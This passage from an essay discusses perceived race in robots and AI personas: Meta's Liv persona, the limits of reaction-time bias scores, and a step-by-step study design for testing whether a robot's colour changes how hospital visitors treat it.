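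Replika and Character.AI let users pick or customise a companion, which leaves the companies with the problem of user choice. Meta designed its own characters and in 2023 introduced them as AI profiles on Instagram and Facebook. One of them, Liv, called herself a "proud Black queer momma of two" and talked about her mother's fried chicken and collard greens. When the profiles went viral in 2025, critics called Liv a caricature and Meta shut the profiles down.

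These findings support a few modest defaults. A persona's instructions should not give it a race unless it needs one. A service that offers several voices should give them all the same range of personalities and vary which voice it presents first. Nobody has shown that these measures reduce bias, but they avoid adding needless stereotypes.

### What a reaction-time score can do for a designer

A company that finds no difference on an IAT or a shooter task could certify a persona as free of bias when its study was too small to detect the bias. If 50 people played Addison's robots-only game and the true bias was as large as in her experiment, the company would fail to detect it more than half the time, and with fewer people it would fail even more often.

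To support a claim that a bias is small, a company has to say beforehand how much bias it would tolerate and then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If there is actually no bias, it would take about 130 players to rule out one as large as 6.5 milliseconds. The result would still apply only to the robots, players and game tested, and the same robot could get a different score in another country.

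Screening users for bias is worse, because one person's score is too unreliable to act on. A care home that kept dark robots away from residents with high scores would have the same problem as a hospital that tested its nurses.

The scores are more useful early in a project, when they can suggest a hypothesis with little effort. If a few hundred people are slower to decide not to shoot a dark version of a new robot, but show no such delay for a dark blue one of the same lightness, the team has a reason to test whether people also avoid the dark version in a corridor. A small average difference in behaviour might matter for a robot that meets thousands of people, but only the corridor study can show whether one exists.

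### Testing a design

A hospital that wants to know whether a robot's colour affects how visitors treat it could proceed as follows.

1. *Choose a behaviour and a difference that would matter.* The robot gives directions, so the behaviour might be whether a visitor follows them. The hospital should decide beforehand whether it would act on a gap of 5 percentage points or only on one of 10.
2. *Check what group people see.* People who take no further part describe the robot in their own words before anyone asks them about its race. In Lau and colleagues' study, about 95 per cent identified the avatar's race and gender as intended. Addison's black Nao, which fewer than half of the players called Black, could not provide as clear a test.
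3. *Include a non-human control.* Alongside a light and a dark skin-toned version, the hospital needs a pale and a dark blue one of the same lightness. If possible it should use several robot models, so that the result doesn't depend on one odd-looking machine.
4. *Register the analysis.* Before collecting data, the researchers publish the main comparison, the number of visitors and the rules for leaving anyone out. Then nobody can pick the most striking of a dozen outcomes afterwards.
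5. *Assign the versions at random and record what people do.* Visitors should meet the robot in the course of an ordinary visit and learn about the study afterwards.

Suppose that 80 per cent of visitors follow the pale robot and both blue ones, but only 70 per cent follow the dark skin-toned one. The hospital needs about 540 visitors for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the gap between the skin tones is larger than the gap between the blues. If 75 per cent follow the dark skin-toned robot, it needs about 2,100 for each. That is a lot for one hospital robot, but a telephone assistant could reach that number in days by giving callers different voices at random.

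Researchers who want to study only an AI persona's voice or name should keep its words the same. They also need to check separately whether the underlying model changes its answers when it is given a different name, gender or race, because callers may be reacting to those changes and not to the voice.

### The case for variety without reaction times

Bartneck told Scientific American that "what we have to be careful about is sensationalism", which applies to designers as well as journalists. A delay of a few milliseconds in a game is not evidence that people will attack dark robots, and it gives a company no reason to stop making them.

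Sparrow's comparison with television assumes that people see most humanoid robots as White, but it doesn't depend on the delay in the shooter task. People's descriptions of ordinary white plastic robots are evidence about that assumption, while shooter scores are not. The rest of the argument is a moral claim about leaving groups out, which no experiment can test.

Sparrow also thinks that engineers bear some responsibility for meanings they never intended, much as writers do for how readers interpret their books. Seaborn mentions Black in Robotics, an organisation that responds to the problem from within the field by trying to change who designs robots. A more diverse team may notice sooner that a joke, a costume or a job turns a robot into a caricature.

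If few people saw white plastic robots as having a race, there would be little to correct, and painting robots in skin tones could lead people to see race where they hadn't before. Variety in colour could also do harm if the dark robots ended up with the menial jobs. So the moral case supports variety within each job, and it allows non-human colours for any robot that doesn't need to resemble a person.
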